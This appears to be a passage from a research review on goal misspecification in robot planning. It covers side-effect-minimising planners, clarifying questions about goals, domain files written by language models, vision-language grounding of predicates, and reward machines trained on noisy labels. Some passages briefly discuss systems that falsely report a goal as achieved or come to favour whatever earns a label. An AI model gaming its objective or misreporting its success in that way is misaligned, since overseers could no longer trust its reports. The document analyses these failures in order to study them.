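3. **The person does not know that the predicate exists.** They would gladly have added `(not (broken glass))`, but the model has thousands of predicates and they never came across this one.
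4. **The predicate does not exist.** The person foresees the crack and has no direct way to write it down.
5. **The model wrongly shows the side effect to be impossible.** The person checks the description of `put-in-sink`, finds no breakage among its effects, and relies on that.
6. **The person expects common sense.** Any human helper would understand that the dishes should arrive in one piece. People without training in planning are especially likely to expect this, and so are people who give instructions in ordinary language.

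A designer can fix a missing predicate by adding it to the vocabulary, and a false prediction by correcting the action's effect. In the other four situations, the existing predicates are sufficient, and a better formula would fix the goal.

This is a position paper, so it has no figures on how often each situation arises. It also makes a case for learned models. Hand-built domains tend to lack the symbols for most side effects, whereas a general-purpose learned model might have predicates for many things that nobody mentioned. A planner could then detect a side effect that the person never considered. This depends on how the model was learned. A method that keeps only the facts relevant to its training tasks will discard `broken` just as a hurried modeller would, so Klassen, McIlraith and Muise want learned models to capture more of each action's effects than one objective needs.

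If the person knows what to forbid, planners can avoid it. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) develops techniques for planning with a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. It is harder to guard against a danger the person has not thought of.

### Planning for the fewest side effects

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the planner choose, among the plans that achieve the goal, one that disturbs as little as possible. It gives three measures of disturbance.

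The simplest is the number of changed facts. If a plan $\pi$ leads from the initial state $s_0$ to the state $s_\pi$, the planner counts

$$\left|\{f \in P \setminus g : f \text{ is true in exactly one of } s_0 \text{ and } s_\pi\}\right|$$

and looks for a plan that reaches the goal $g$ with the lowest count. This does less for the kitchen than one might hope. Take the original request to clear the table. Pushing the glass and the plate off the table makes two unrequested facts true, one `on-floor` for each item. Carrying them to the sink also makes two true, one `in-sink` for each. The measure gives a tie. If the domain had `broken` and predicted it, pushing would change at least three facts, and the robot would carry. (The designer could also give some facts more weight than others, but then somebody has to know which ones matter.)

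The other two measures concern what the plan takes away from other agents. Let $H$ be a list of pairs, each made up of an agent $i$ and a goal $\hat{g}$ that $i$ could have reached before the robot acted. The score of a plan is the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach:

$$\sum_{(\hat{g}, i) \in H} w(\hat{g}, i) \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\,i \text{ cannot reach } \hat{g} \text{ from } s_\pi\right].$$

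If each weight is the probability that this agent acts next with this goal, the plan with the lowest score gives the next agent the best chance of still being able to reach its goal. The third measure counts blocked policies instead of blocked goals, where a policy is the agent's existing way of reaching its goal. This is stricter because an unreachable goal blocks every policy for it, but an agent whose policy is blocked may still be able to reach its goal another way. Both measures assume that the other agents wait until the robot has finished.

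Klassen and colleagues do not write a new planner for any of this. They translate each problem into a larger one with action costs, which existing planners can solve. For changed facts, the translation works like this:

1. The original actions are free. Once the original goal holds, the planner can apply a special action, `end`, after which no original action is available.
2. Every fact outside the goal now needs a tick. If the fact has its initial value, the tick is free. If it has changed, the tick costs 1.
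3. The new goal is that every fact has its tick.

The optimal plan for the new problem therefore begins with a plan for the old one that changes the fewest facts. The translation for other agents' goals is more elaborate. After the robot reaches its goal, the planner saves a copy of the state, searches for actions by which another agent reaches its own goal, restores the copy, and moves on to the next pair in $H$. It can skip a pair, but incurs a penalty equal to that pair's weight.

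### The oil-leaking truck

In the main example, a robot truck shares a grid with walls with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and the animals cannot enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, but its goal is only to reach a factory and includes no condition about oil or animals.

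| What the planner minimised | Changed facts | Animal goals blocked | Animal policies blocked | Planning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No side effects | 17 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked policies | – | – | 1 of 3 | 6.5 s |
| Blocked goals | – | 1 of 3 | – | 38.0 s |

The truck that minimises changed facts leaves the grid tidier but still blocks both animals completely, because an oily cell counts the same whether or not it lies on anyone's path. The truck that minimises blocked goals has a reason to clean the cells that block the animals. One such plan lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to change its planned route.

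Choosing a plan because it changes fewer facts can backfire. In one version of Floor Tile, a domain in which robots paint tiles, such a plan changed two facts instead of six but prevented another agent from reaching a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan.

The experiments cover 12 problems. In seven of them, an ordinary plan blocked no goals, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works than that planners often need it. The method is also slow. In one storage problem, tripling the number of objects by adding ones irrelevant to the task raised the planning time for changed facts from 7 to 164 seconds.

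A bigger limitation is that a planner cannot penalise a side effect for which it has no predicate. The researchers wrote the wildlife domain by hand and included the oil. If they had left it out, the truck would drive straight to the factory, the animals' routes would look clear in the model, and all three methods would ignore the oil trail. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a representation rich enough to tell, for instance, whether a vase is broken.

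The list $H$ can have gaps too. The researchers put the beaver's and the raccoon's goals on it themselves, and they warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list could disrupt others even more. One partial way around both gaps is to have the planner produce several different plans and let a person choose. Someone who knows that plates crack glasses might pick the right order even if the model has no word for it. (Other methods ask users directly which changes are acceptable.)

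### False expectations about the robot

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) attributes misspecification to people's mistaken expectations of the robot. People choose a goal by imagining what the robot will do with it. If they are wrong about what the robot can do or about the current state of the world, the goal can lead to results they never imagined, even if it would have worked well for the robot they had in mind.

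In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, which are stale and at the bottom of the cupboard. The user assumed the leaves would be good and did not think to say so. Asking "is that all you want?" would not help, because users don't mention what they take for granted about a task, such as that tea should contain water.

The robot has one more source of information. The user also describes how they expect the robot to proceed: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top shelf, and make tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, so the plan is useless as a plan. But if the robot has a model of what the user believes about it, it can simulate the plan in that model and see what end state the user expected. Let $S_H$ be that end state, $g_H$ the stated goal and $g^*$ the true one. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that

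$$g_H \subseteq g^* \subseteq S_H.$$

The stated goal may leave out things the user wants, but it includes nothing they don't want. Everything they want is true at the end of the plan they imagined.

1. If the robot can reach a state that contains all of $S_H$, it does so and asks nothing. Whatever the true goal is, this state satisfies it.
2. Otherwise it asks about individual facts in $S_H$, such as "do you care whether I use the ladder?" It starts with the questions whose answers should do most to settle whether the robot can achieve the true goal.
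3. After a "yes", it adds the fact to the goal. If the goal is now impossible, it stops and reports that no plan exists.
4. After a "no", it drops the fact. If it can now achieve the confirmed facts together with all those it has not asked about, it stops asking and acts.

To order its questions, the algorithm estimates how likely each fact $f$ is to belong to the true goal:

$$p(f \in g^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,\left|\,|\pi_H| - |\pi_f|\,\right|}.$$

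Here $|\pi_H|$ is the length of the user's plan, $|\pi_f|$ is the length of the shortest plan, in the user's model, for the stated goal plus $f$, and a larger $\beta$ represents a more rational user. People usually have a reason for a detour such as fetching a ladder, so if wanting good leaves would explain it, the user probably wants good leaves. In the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average before it had a plan.

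Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, with simulated users whose models lacked some preconditions and effects. In 13 problems it needed no questions, because the robot could reproduce the whole expected end state. Among the rest, one Rover problem took 29 questions on average instead of 55, but three Logistics problems still took 10 or 11 out of a possible 12.

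This method prevents the original kitchen accident. The person who said "clear the table" pictured the robot carrying things to the sink. Simulating that plan gives an end state with both items in the sink. The robot can reach that state, so it carries them there without asking for clarification.

It does not save the glass under the plate. The method assumes that the user and the robot share the same set of facts, an assumption that Mechergui and Sreedharan say other methods can relax. If that set has no `broken`, the expected end state does not contain an intact glass and the robot never asks about one. The user may even have described the safe order, plate first, but the robot reproduces the end state and not the sequence, so it is free to swap them. The two accounts also disagree about whose model is wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the robot's model as the true one and correct for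 the user's mistakes. When the vocabulary is too small, the user may understand the kitchen perfectly and the robot's model is what needs correcting. (They carried the idea over to Markov decision processes and misspecified rewards in *Expectation Alignment* (2024).)

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models could do this reasoning instead. They gave open-weight models the robot's model, the user's mistaken model, the user's plan and an incomplete goal, and asked for the complete goal. None of the models asked a question unprompted, though a prompt that demands an answer gives them little reason to. Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting the whole goal right in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the domain.

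The researchers then had the models write questions, which another language model answered with access to the true goal. With one pair of matching prompts, this raised Gemma-4-26B's score on Blocks World from 13% to 42%, but it lowered Qwen's score in four of five domains. This may be partly because the models added too many goals. The share of Qwen's outputs that included goals the user did not have rose from 11% to 36%. An extra goal is also a misspecification, since the robot may rearrange things the person was happy to leave alone. The other model's answers were also sometimes unreliable, so a real user might have helped more. The models tested were fairly small, and the study did not include the leading commercial ones.

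### Action models written by language models

Language models now write domain files as well as goals. This puts the goal and the model back in the hands of one author, but that author is not the person who gave the instruction. How visible an omission is depends on what is missing:

| Missing from the domain file | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| An action, or an effect that the goal needs | The planner finds no plan. |
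| A precondition | The planner finds a plan, and the action fails or does damage during execution. |
| An unwanted effect | The plan runs, the goal holds at the end, and the damage is not in the model. |

A solvability test catches only the omissions in the first row. It may encourage the omissions in the second row, because deleting a precondition never invalidates a plan and sometimes makes one possible.

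*UniDomain* (2025), a system that learns a PDDL domain from demonstrations by real robots, illustrates the visible kind of omission. Of the domains that failed during learning, 39% lacked a critical action. A refinement loop corrected all of these failures. When the system later planned for new tasks, missing actions or predicates still accounted for a third of its failures.

Missing preconditions are often ones nobody thinks to write down, as in the ring-sorting errors that Laule and colleagues found. Their description includes the rule that the arm has to move to a peg before it can pick up a ring there, but omits the rule that a ring with another on top of it cannot be picked up. How well the critic catches such gaps depends on the language model. When Gemma 4 31B replaced DeepSeek v4 Flash, the number of failed plans rose from 9 to 31, and Laule and colleagues observe that Gemma frequently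 failed to point out what was wrong with a plan.

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models leave out preconditions and effects that matter for safety. Thirteen models were given household scenarios and the name of an action, and asked for its preconditions and effects. In the malicious scenarios, the model had to predict the action's harmful effects. In the others, it had to supply the preconditions that make the action safe, such as removing a sandwich's flammable wrapper before putting the sandwich in the toaster. The best average match with the reference was 55% for harmful effects and 68% for safe preconditions.

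The same models were good at refusing malicious commands. GPT-4o refused 97% of them, but its descriptions of the harmful effects matched the reference only 54% of the time. Apparently a model can recognise a harmful command without being able to write down what the harm is, and a planner can use only what is written down. The scoring counts matching conditions, so it probably penalises some reasonable alternatives. The models are also old now.

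Newer models still leave a lot out when the situation is open-ended. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on turning descriptions into formal games with several agents and uncertain outcomes. These games are richer than PDDL domains but serve the same purpose. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of the 135 results passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference. In these simple games, the models mostly added things. Opus 5 gave one game 101 states, partly by inventing bids that the rules excluded.

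For open-ended situations with scarce resources or conflicting interests, four of the five language models covered only 21% to 38% of the reference structure, although 77% to 86% of what they wrote was in the reference. Opus 5 covered 72% but added more structure that wasn't in the reference. Many of the missing elements were agents. Depending on the scenario, the generated domain models had on average between 30% and 77% of the required number of agents.

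These references are based on the researchers' own criteria, without human annotators so far, and some of the shorter models may be legitimate simplifications. The missing agents still matter because Klassen and colleagues' method protects only agents that the model contains. If the language model that writes the wildlife domain omits the beaver, the method won't penalize a plan that blocks it.

Language models have become better at finding such errors. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for generated domains, a model that looked for semantic errors such as missing preconditions was right 55% of the time, close to chance. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, asked models to repair 12 standard domains from an earlier benchmark, whose creators had removed and added preconditions and effects at random. Given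 only the domain file, the best model, GLM 5.2, found 83% of the needed edits, and 93% of the edits it proposed were right. The original domains are widely published, so the models may have remembered some of them. The instructions also forbade new predicates, so even a perfect repair of the kitchen domain under these rules would not have added `broken`.

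## Reading the planner's symbols from images

Suppose someone adds `broken` to the kitchen domain and correctly describes everything that breaks a glass. The planner still needs input on whether the glass on the table is broken now, which the robot can determine only from its sensors. Connecting a symbol to the observations in which it is true is called *grounding*. Grounding used to require a classifier trained for the particular domain. Many systems now use a vision-language model instead, which takes an image and a text prompt and outputs text.

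### One question per fact

*Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of the method. Before every action, the system looks up the action's preconditions in the domain file and uses a hand-written template to turn each one into a question. The precondition `in_hand(A)` becomes "Is object A in a robot's hand?" A vision-language model answers from the robot's current camera image, and the system uses the answers to update the planner's state.

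Merler and colleagues use a fuller loop in their ViPlan benchmark:

1. The model answers a yes-no question about every fact that might hold at the start, and a classical planner makes a plan from the resulting state.
2. Before each action, the model answers questions about the action's preconditions.
3. After the action, it answers questions about the effects.
4. If any answer differs from what the domain file predicts, the system treats its whole state as unreliable. It asks about every fact again and makes a new plan.

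A yes-or-no answer can't represent facts that the image leaves unclear. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) lets the model answer "unknown", but then treats that answer as "false". This is cautious when the planner needs a fact to be true, since the robot won't assume that a cupboard it can't see is open, but it is risky when the planner needs a fact to be false. If the goal includes `(not (broken glass))` and a pan hides the glass, "unknown" becomes "not broken", and that part of the goal counts as achieved.

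### Planning with and without symbols

The 2026 revision of ViPlan compares two ways of using the same vision-language model. In grounded planning, the model answers the questions and a classical planner chooses the actions. In direct planning, the model receives the image, the goal and the list of actions, and chooses the actions itself.

The two domains, Blocksworld and a simulated household, each have 75 tasks split evenly into three levels of difficulty. Blocksworld uses realistic pictures of coloured blocks in columns. In the household, a robot sorts books, packs food or puts away toys. The main results are averages over five open models, which Merler and colleagues selected from 21, and over four variants of each method.

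An earlier comparison by another group strongly favoured the symbolic system, but only that system could replan when something went wrong. In ViPlan both systems can replan: even when the direct planner writes a full plan, the robot executes only the first action, and the model then plans again from a new image.

| Tasks | Grounded planning | Direct planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Blocksworld, all** | **46%** | **9%** |
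| Simple | 67% | 22% |
| Medium | 47% | 6% |
| Hard | 24% | 1% |
| **Household, all** | **5%** | **34%** |
| Simple | 11% | 58% |
| Medium | 1% | 27% |
| Hard | 3% | 18% |

In the household domain, the robot sees only part of the scene, so the simulator gave both methods facts about whatever was out of view, as true-or-false values for the grounded planner and as sentences for the direct one. It also labeled identical objects so that the model could tell `book_1` from `book_2`. Apart from occasional failures, the simulator moved the scene directly to a valid result of each action, so neither method had to handle motor control. A planner that received the full true state could solve every household task. The 5% therefore mostly measures how well the models read the scene.

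Individual models varied widely around these averages. With grounded planning, InternVL3.5 38B solved 83% of the Blocksworld tasks and Gemma-3 27B solved 7%. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, showed the same reversal between domains as the open models. It dates from December 2025, so current models may well read these scenes better.

Direct planning's lead in the household domain doesn't mean that it saw more. Merler and colleagues reran InternVL3.5 38B with a blank image in place of the camera view and left all the text unchanged. Grounded planning fell to zero in both domains. Direct planning fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household domain, so the text and the model's general knowledge of households were apparently enough for many tasks. On the simple household tasks it even rose from 44% to 64%, though on the hard ones it fell from 20% to zero. (Each level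 has only 25 tasks, so these are changes of five tasks.)

The accuracy of individual answers explains much of the difference between domains. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost perfect on which column is to the left of another and on which block is on which. They did somewhat worse on `clear`, which asks whether a block is the topmost in its column. In the household domain, some predicates were close to a coin flip. These are the figures for grounded planning on the medium household tasks:

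| Predicate | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `holding` | 95% | 90% |
| `ontop` | 94% | 88% |
| `inside` | 94% | 83% |
| `nextto` | 64% | 55% |
| `open` | 53% | 48% |
| `reachable` | 42% | 55% |

*SYMBOLIZER* (2026), another system that fills in a planner's symbols with a vision-language model, also found relations harder than objects. Its models list the objects in a scene very reliably but do much worse on the predicates that relate them. The questions about predicates use the list of objects, so a mistake in the list carries over into the facts.

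### How small errors add up

If a plan depends on $n$ answers, each right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, then all the answers are right with probability $p^n$. An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 answers.

| Accuracy of one answer | All of 20 right | All of 120 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 82% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

High accuracy on a benchmark of separate questions can still be too low for planning. Gemma-3 27B correctly answered 93% of the questions on medium Blocksworld tasks but solved none of the 25 tasks.

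Real errors aren't independent, though, so the formula can be far off. The hard Blocksworld tasks have six blocks and four columns, which gives 60 facts about the blocks alone (30 about which block is on which, 24 about columns and six about which blocks are clear). At 98% accuracy, the formula gives a 30% chance of getting all 60 right in even the first reading. But InternVL3.5 38B had that accuracy and solved 60% of the tasks.

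One reason is that some errors don't matter to the plan. The smaller InternVL3.5 8B also answered 98% of the questions on the hard tasks correctly, but it solved only 8% of them. The two models make different mistakes:

| Model | `on` | `clear` | Hard tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 95% | 100% | 60% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98% | 81% | 8% |

Every move in this domain has `clear` as a precondition, and none has `on`. The smaller model's errors are in `clear`, the predicate that determines which moves are available. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so a designer judging whether a model is good enough should look at each predicate separately and at what the plan uses it for.

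Errors also cluster, because when the model mistakes one object for another, it gets several facts wrong at once. For a given accuracy, this makes a flawless run more likely than $p^n$, since the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. It also makes those runs harder to recover. Merler and colleagues ran the models without random sampling, so repeating a question about the same image should produce the same wrong answer. In one variant, they told the model which of its answers had come before a failed or cancelled action, and success hardly changed.

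The loop recovers from random execution failures much better than from misread images. In a preliminary version of the benchmark, each Blocksworld action had a 10% chance of failing, and InternVL3.5 38B still solved 68% of the hard tasks. Retrying a failed move has a fresh 90% chance of success, but looking again at a misleading image may have almost no chance of correcting the error.

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) gives the planner the model's uncertainty instead of a yes-or-no answer. In one example, a robot has to put a book on a shelf, but the model mistakes a radio behind the robot's gripper for the book in its hand. A system that treats this answer as certain sends the robot to the shelf with an empty gripper.

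Their method takes the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" for each fact and rescales them to sum to 1. Call the rescaled probability of "true" $p$. If the likeliest answer is "null", meaning that the image does not settle the matter, then $p$ is 0.5. Each new image updates the belief $\beta$ that the fact holds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta) \leftarrow \operatorname{logit}(\beta) + \operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

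An image with $p = 0.5$ adds no information. The system then takes the smallest set of states whose total probability reaches a threshold $\theta$ and looks for a single plan that works from all of them. This approach solved more simulated household tasks than planning from yes-or-no answers did.

The method still assumes that facts are independent, apart from constraints it derives from the domain file, such as which facts exclude each other. Azran and colleagues note that correlations outside these constraints may enlarge the set of states and make the plan overcautious. More worryingly, the update counts every image as new evidence. Three views from the same misleading angle, each with $p = 0.8$, raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.94, then 0.98, even though the second and third views may add almost no information.

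### Errors that block the goal and errors that fake it

The effect of a wrong answer depends on how the planner uses the fact. The test from the background section separates three cases by holding one component's objective fixed and improving only how well the component achieves it.

Suppose the model gets an initial fact wrong, marking the robot's hand as empty when the hand is holding a sponge. The plan then starts with `pick-up`, which can't work. A more accurate image model would fix this, while a better planner would have no effect on the error or the harm it does. The goal is still correct, so this is a capability failure.

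Merler and colleagues give one example of a misread precondition ruling out a possible action and one of it permitting an impossible action. In Blocksworld, a model judged that an orange block was not the topmost in its column, although it was. This ruled out a move that the task needed, so the planner found no plan and the run ended. In the household domain, the goal was for two windows to be open, and a model read an open window as closed. The planner tried to open it and the simulator rejected the action, a cycle that can repeat indefinitely. These too are capability failures, since more accurate answers would have got the robot to the person's goal. They look harmless in the simulator because it rejects impossible actions and leaves the scene unchanged, but a real robot that reads a shut cupboard as open may push the glass into the door.

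**The model can wrongly read a goal as achieved.** If the model in the window example instead reads a closed window as open, the goal appears to hold, so the planner returns an empty plan and the robot reports success. In the kitchen example, if a napkin covers the plate, the model finds nothing on the table and the robot stops. The method of Azran and colleagues has the same weakness, because its loop ends once the belief that the goal holds reaches $\theta$.

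This third error changes what counts as success. The formal goal's set $G$ contains every run whose labels satisfy the goal, so a false goal label adds runs that the person would reject. A false precondition only blocks the way to $G$. The test agrees if the labels stay fixed and the planner improves. When the detector for `in-sink` accepts a glass balanced on the rim, a faster planner gets the glass to the rim sooner, and if the system learns its action descriptions from the same labels, it may come to prefer the rim because it is closer. The detector has failed at its own task, but the planner has received a wrong objective and is pursuing it well. (The problem grows when the labels also train a skill, since training then favours whatever earns the label.)

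Most of the failures in ViPlan seem to be capability failures. The benchmark supplied correct goals, and when Merler and colleagues inspected failed runs of grounded planning by hand, they found that the main cause was incorrect readings of preconditions. They don't report how many runs stopped because the goal wrongly looked achieved, so we don't know how common this more worrying error is. Accuracy on `open` was near 50%, so the error is unlikely to be negligible for goals about windows or drawers.

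A system can also get the goal wrong before it acts, when it states the goal in terms of the objects it sees. *SYMBOLIZER* identifies this step as the current bottleneck. Performance on this step varied a lot between models and dropped for the smaller ones on real photographs.

### When the classifier means something else

The errors discussed so far are ones that a better model would avoid. Some disagreements, however, are about what the word means, and these can persist even when the model improves.

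"Reachable" has at least two meanings in ViPlan's household domain. The model is asked whether an object is within reach. In the domain file, going to an object makes it reachable and all others unreachable, except for things inside it if it is an open container. If the robot goes to a book with a cup right beside it, the cup is unreachable in the planner's state, but anyone looking at the picture would say it is within reach. "Next to" also differs from ordinary English. Placing the cup next to the plate makes "the cup is next to the plate" true but does not change whether "the plate is next to the cup" is true.

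Merler and colleagues say accuracy on these predicates is low partly because the predicates require interpretation. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be sensible uses of the English words. Defining the predicate more clearly in the question might remove such disagreements, but more training on ordinary pictures would not.

The template can itself introduce a difference. In *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models*, placing one object on another requires the robot to be near the second object. The template for `near(B)` is "Is there an object B in the image?" A model that made no perceptual errors would answer yes for a table across the room.

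In these cases the domain file at least shows how the planner uses the word. A mismatch between the model and the user is harder to find. Suppose the goal is that every glass in the cupboard is clean. The model labels a glass clean if it has no visible marks, but the user means that somebody has washed it since it was last used. The two criteria match for nearly every glass, but they differ for an unwashed one that held only water, and changing the angle or the camera won't help. "Small" has the same problem if the user means small for a serving dish and the model compares the dish with everything else on the table.

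This is goal misspecification by the test, because a more capable robot puts more unwashed glasses in the cupboard, and detecting visible marks more accurately doesn't help. If the people who labelled the test images also went by visible marks, the model could score 100% on accuracy, so the score wouldn't reveal the problem. It resembles the `fragile` case in the section on domain models, where the user misunderstood a predicate, except that here nobody has written down the definition the user would need to check.

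One way to find such a difference is to have the user label borderline examples and compare those labels with the model's. Ordinary errors should be scattered and should often change with the viewpoint. A difference of meaning produces stable disagreements, mostly in the same direction, such as a row of glasses that the model classifies as clean and the user does not.

Rewording the question wouldn't fix this, because no single image shows whether somebody has washed a glass. The designer could instead add a predicate `washed`, which the washing action makes true and the planner stores. But the stored value becomes wrong if someone drinks from the glass and puts it back while the robot is in another room.

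## Reward machines that learn from mistaken labels

Mistaken labels can also affect a controller's training. Suppose an engineer trains the kitchen robot with a reward machine, an automaton that takes propositions as input and outputs reward, and the detector for `in-sink` accepts a glass balanced on the rim. The labels determine both the machine's state, which is part of the policy's input, and when the machine gives reward. If only the state is wrong, the policy is trained on the correct reward but has wrong information about its progress. If the reward is wrong, the policy learns a different task. The robot may leave glasses on the rim in either case, so diagnosing the fault requires knowing exactly which signal trained the policy.

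### Three ways to track the machine's state

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study the problem of tracking the reward machine's state on its own. During training, a true labelling function drives the machine and determines the reward, but the policy never sees the true labels. It instead gets the output of an *abstraction model*, such as a classifier, a sensor or a pretrained vision-language model, which can be wrong.

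The system has to estimate the machine's current state $u_t$ from the history $h_t$ of observations and actions. A probability distribution over the machine's states is called a *belief*, written $\tilde{u}_t$, and the best possible belief is $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$. Li and colleagues compare three rules for computing a belief.

- **Naive.** The model $M$ outputs a definite set of propositions, and the rule treats it as true: $\hat{u}_t = \delta_u(\hat{u}_{t-1}, M(h_t))$, where $\delta_u$ is the machine's transition function. One wrong label puts the machine in the wrong state, and later estimates build on that state.
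- **Independent Belief Updating (IBU).** The model outputs a probability for each possible set of propositions $\sigma$, and the rule spreads the belief accordingly:

$$\tilde{u}_t[u] = \sum_{\sigma,\,u'} \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u', \sigma) = u]\;\tilde{u}_{t-1}[u']\;M(h_t)[\sigma].$$

- **Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM).** The model reads the whole history and outputs the belief over machine states directly: $\tilde{u}_t = M(h_t)$. It could be a recurrent network trained on histories paired with the true machine states.

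A rule is *consistent* if some ideal model would make it output exactly $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$ for every history. All three rules are consistent when the policy can observe the full state of the environment, because an ideal model could then reproduce the true labels. Only TDM is guaranteed to be consistent when part of the state is hidden.

The counterexamples in the proofs amount to a coin under a cup. The coin is heads or tails for the whole episode, and the machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ if the coin is heads. While the cup stays down, the right belief in $u_1$ is 0.5. Naive can't output 0.5, since it always picks one state. IBU can, but if the cup is then lifted to reveal tails, the right belief in $u_1$ becomes zero. No label can bring IBU's belief back below 0.5, because it has already moved half its probability to $u_1$ and the machine has no transition out of that state.

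TDM is consistent almost by definition, because its ideal model is the correct belief. We can't infer from this how hard that model is to learn.

### Digging twice in the same place

The gold-mining problem shows how IBU can go wrong even when the policy observes the full state. A robot on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for digging up at least one piece of gold and taking it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't tell from gold. Its abstraction model gives each cell a fixed probability of containing gold.

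If a cell has a 0.3 probability of containing gold, IBU's belief that the robot has gold is 0.3 after one dig. A second dig in the same cell gives another label with probability 0.3, which IBU treats as independent of the first, so the belief rises to $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. After $k$ digs it is $1 - 0.7^k$.

| Digs in the same cell | IBU's belief in having gold | Correct belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
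| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The correct belief stays at 0.3 because either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does. (This cell must contain pyrite, because Li and colleagues say that a 50% cut-off would mislabel only one cell, a pyrite cell with a probability of 0.6.) The errors are correlated, so repeating the query repeats the mistake, but IBU counts each repetition as new evidence. Azran and colleagues' method of updating beliefs from camera images has the same weakness when several images come from one misleading angle.

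Accordingly, the robot trained with IBU dug repeatedly in the same cells before going to the depot. With Naive, it usually dug once in the nearby 0.6 cell, registered the pyrite as gold and went straight to the depot. With TDM, it dug in several different cells, which does raise the chance of having gold. TDM here was IBU modified so that only the first dig in a cell could change the belief. That fix works on a small grid, but a robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it needs a model trained to recognise when two labels depend on the same fact.

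### The red light and the kitchen

In the Traffic Light task, a vehicle drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home. It gets a reward for each stage and, if it has run a red light, a penalty when it arrives home. The vehicle has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it crosses in reverse.

With Naive tracking, the vehicle learned to reverse through the intersection, even when the light was red. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label for an unseen light is "not red", and Naive therefore records no violation. With IBU or TDM, part of the belief moves to the state in which the vehicle has run a red light. The vehicles trained with these methods faced the intersection and waited for green.

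In the Kitchen task, a household robot starts in the foyer and has to make sure that the dishes are washed, the stove is wiped and the bin is empty before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done from the start, which the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. With IBU, the robot wandered around outside the kitchen and never did the chores. At every step the labeller gave each chore a one-in-three chance of being done, and IBU treated each step's estimate as independent of the earlier ones. After $t$ steps its belief that a given chore is done is $1 - (2/3)^t$. After ten steps that is 98% per chore and about 95% for all three, whereas the true chance that all three were done from the start is 1 in 27.

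Naive solved the Kitchen task even though it tracked the chores incorrectly. It rounded each chore's one-in-three chance of being done down to "not done", so it recorded every chore as unfinished and the robot went in to do them. Naive had run red lights elsewhere, but its error was harmless in the kitchen, where the rule that had waited for green left the dishes dirty. Which error does harm depends on the task, so a designer can't choose one rule as the safer option for every task.

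The mistake is in how IBU combines the labeller's answers, so a better labeller wouldn't have helped. Given what the robot can see from the foyer, a probability of one in three is correct at every step. In both tasks, Li and colleagues kept training the abstraction models on new data from the policy, to check that the difficulty remained with practically unlimited data.

A policy can sometimes work around poor tracking of the machine's state. In a third task, a robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour matches an instruction. The labels are least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, so the car can avoid the uncertainty by driving closer. All three rules led to effective policies in this task, though only TDM tracked the state well on random trajectories.

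### Whether the goal or the tracking was at fault

The noisy labels never determined these robots' reward, even though the robots look as if they were pursuing those labels instead of the task. Li and colleagues trained every policy on the true reward, which the machine computed from true labels. The noisy labels affected only the belief that the policy received as input. After training, the policy ran on that belief without access to the true labels.

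The tracking was therefore at fault, and these are capability failures. They also meet the report's test for capability failures, because a policy that did better on its training reward would have waited for green and cleaned the kitchen. The Traffic Light experiment comes close to showing directly that the tracking was at fault, since changing only how the system tracked the machine's state changed the behaviour from reversing to waiting. Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of abstraction model doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because a policy given the full history can always ignore a bad tracker.

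It is less obvious why the true penalty didn't teach the Naive vehicle to stop reversing. An earlier version of the work, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), says this kind of tracking would give the agent an incentive to drive backwards. That can't be literally right for the 2024 experiments, because the reward was true and reversing through a red light lowered it. A more likely but untested explanation is that the vehicle couldn't connect the penalty to its cause. The penalty came at the end of the trip, when Naive's state was the same whether the light had been red or green. The policy network had its own memory, but training sent error signals back through only four steps of it.

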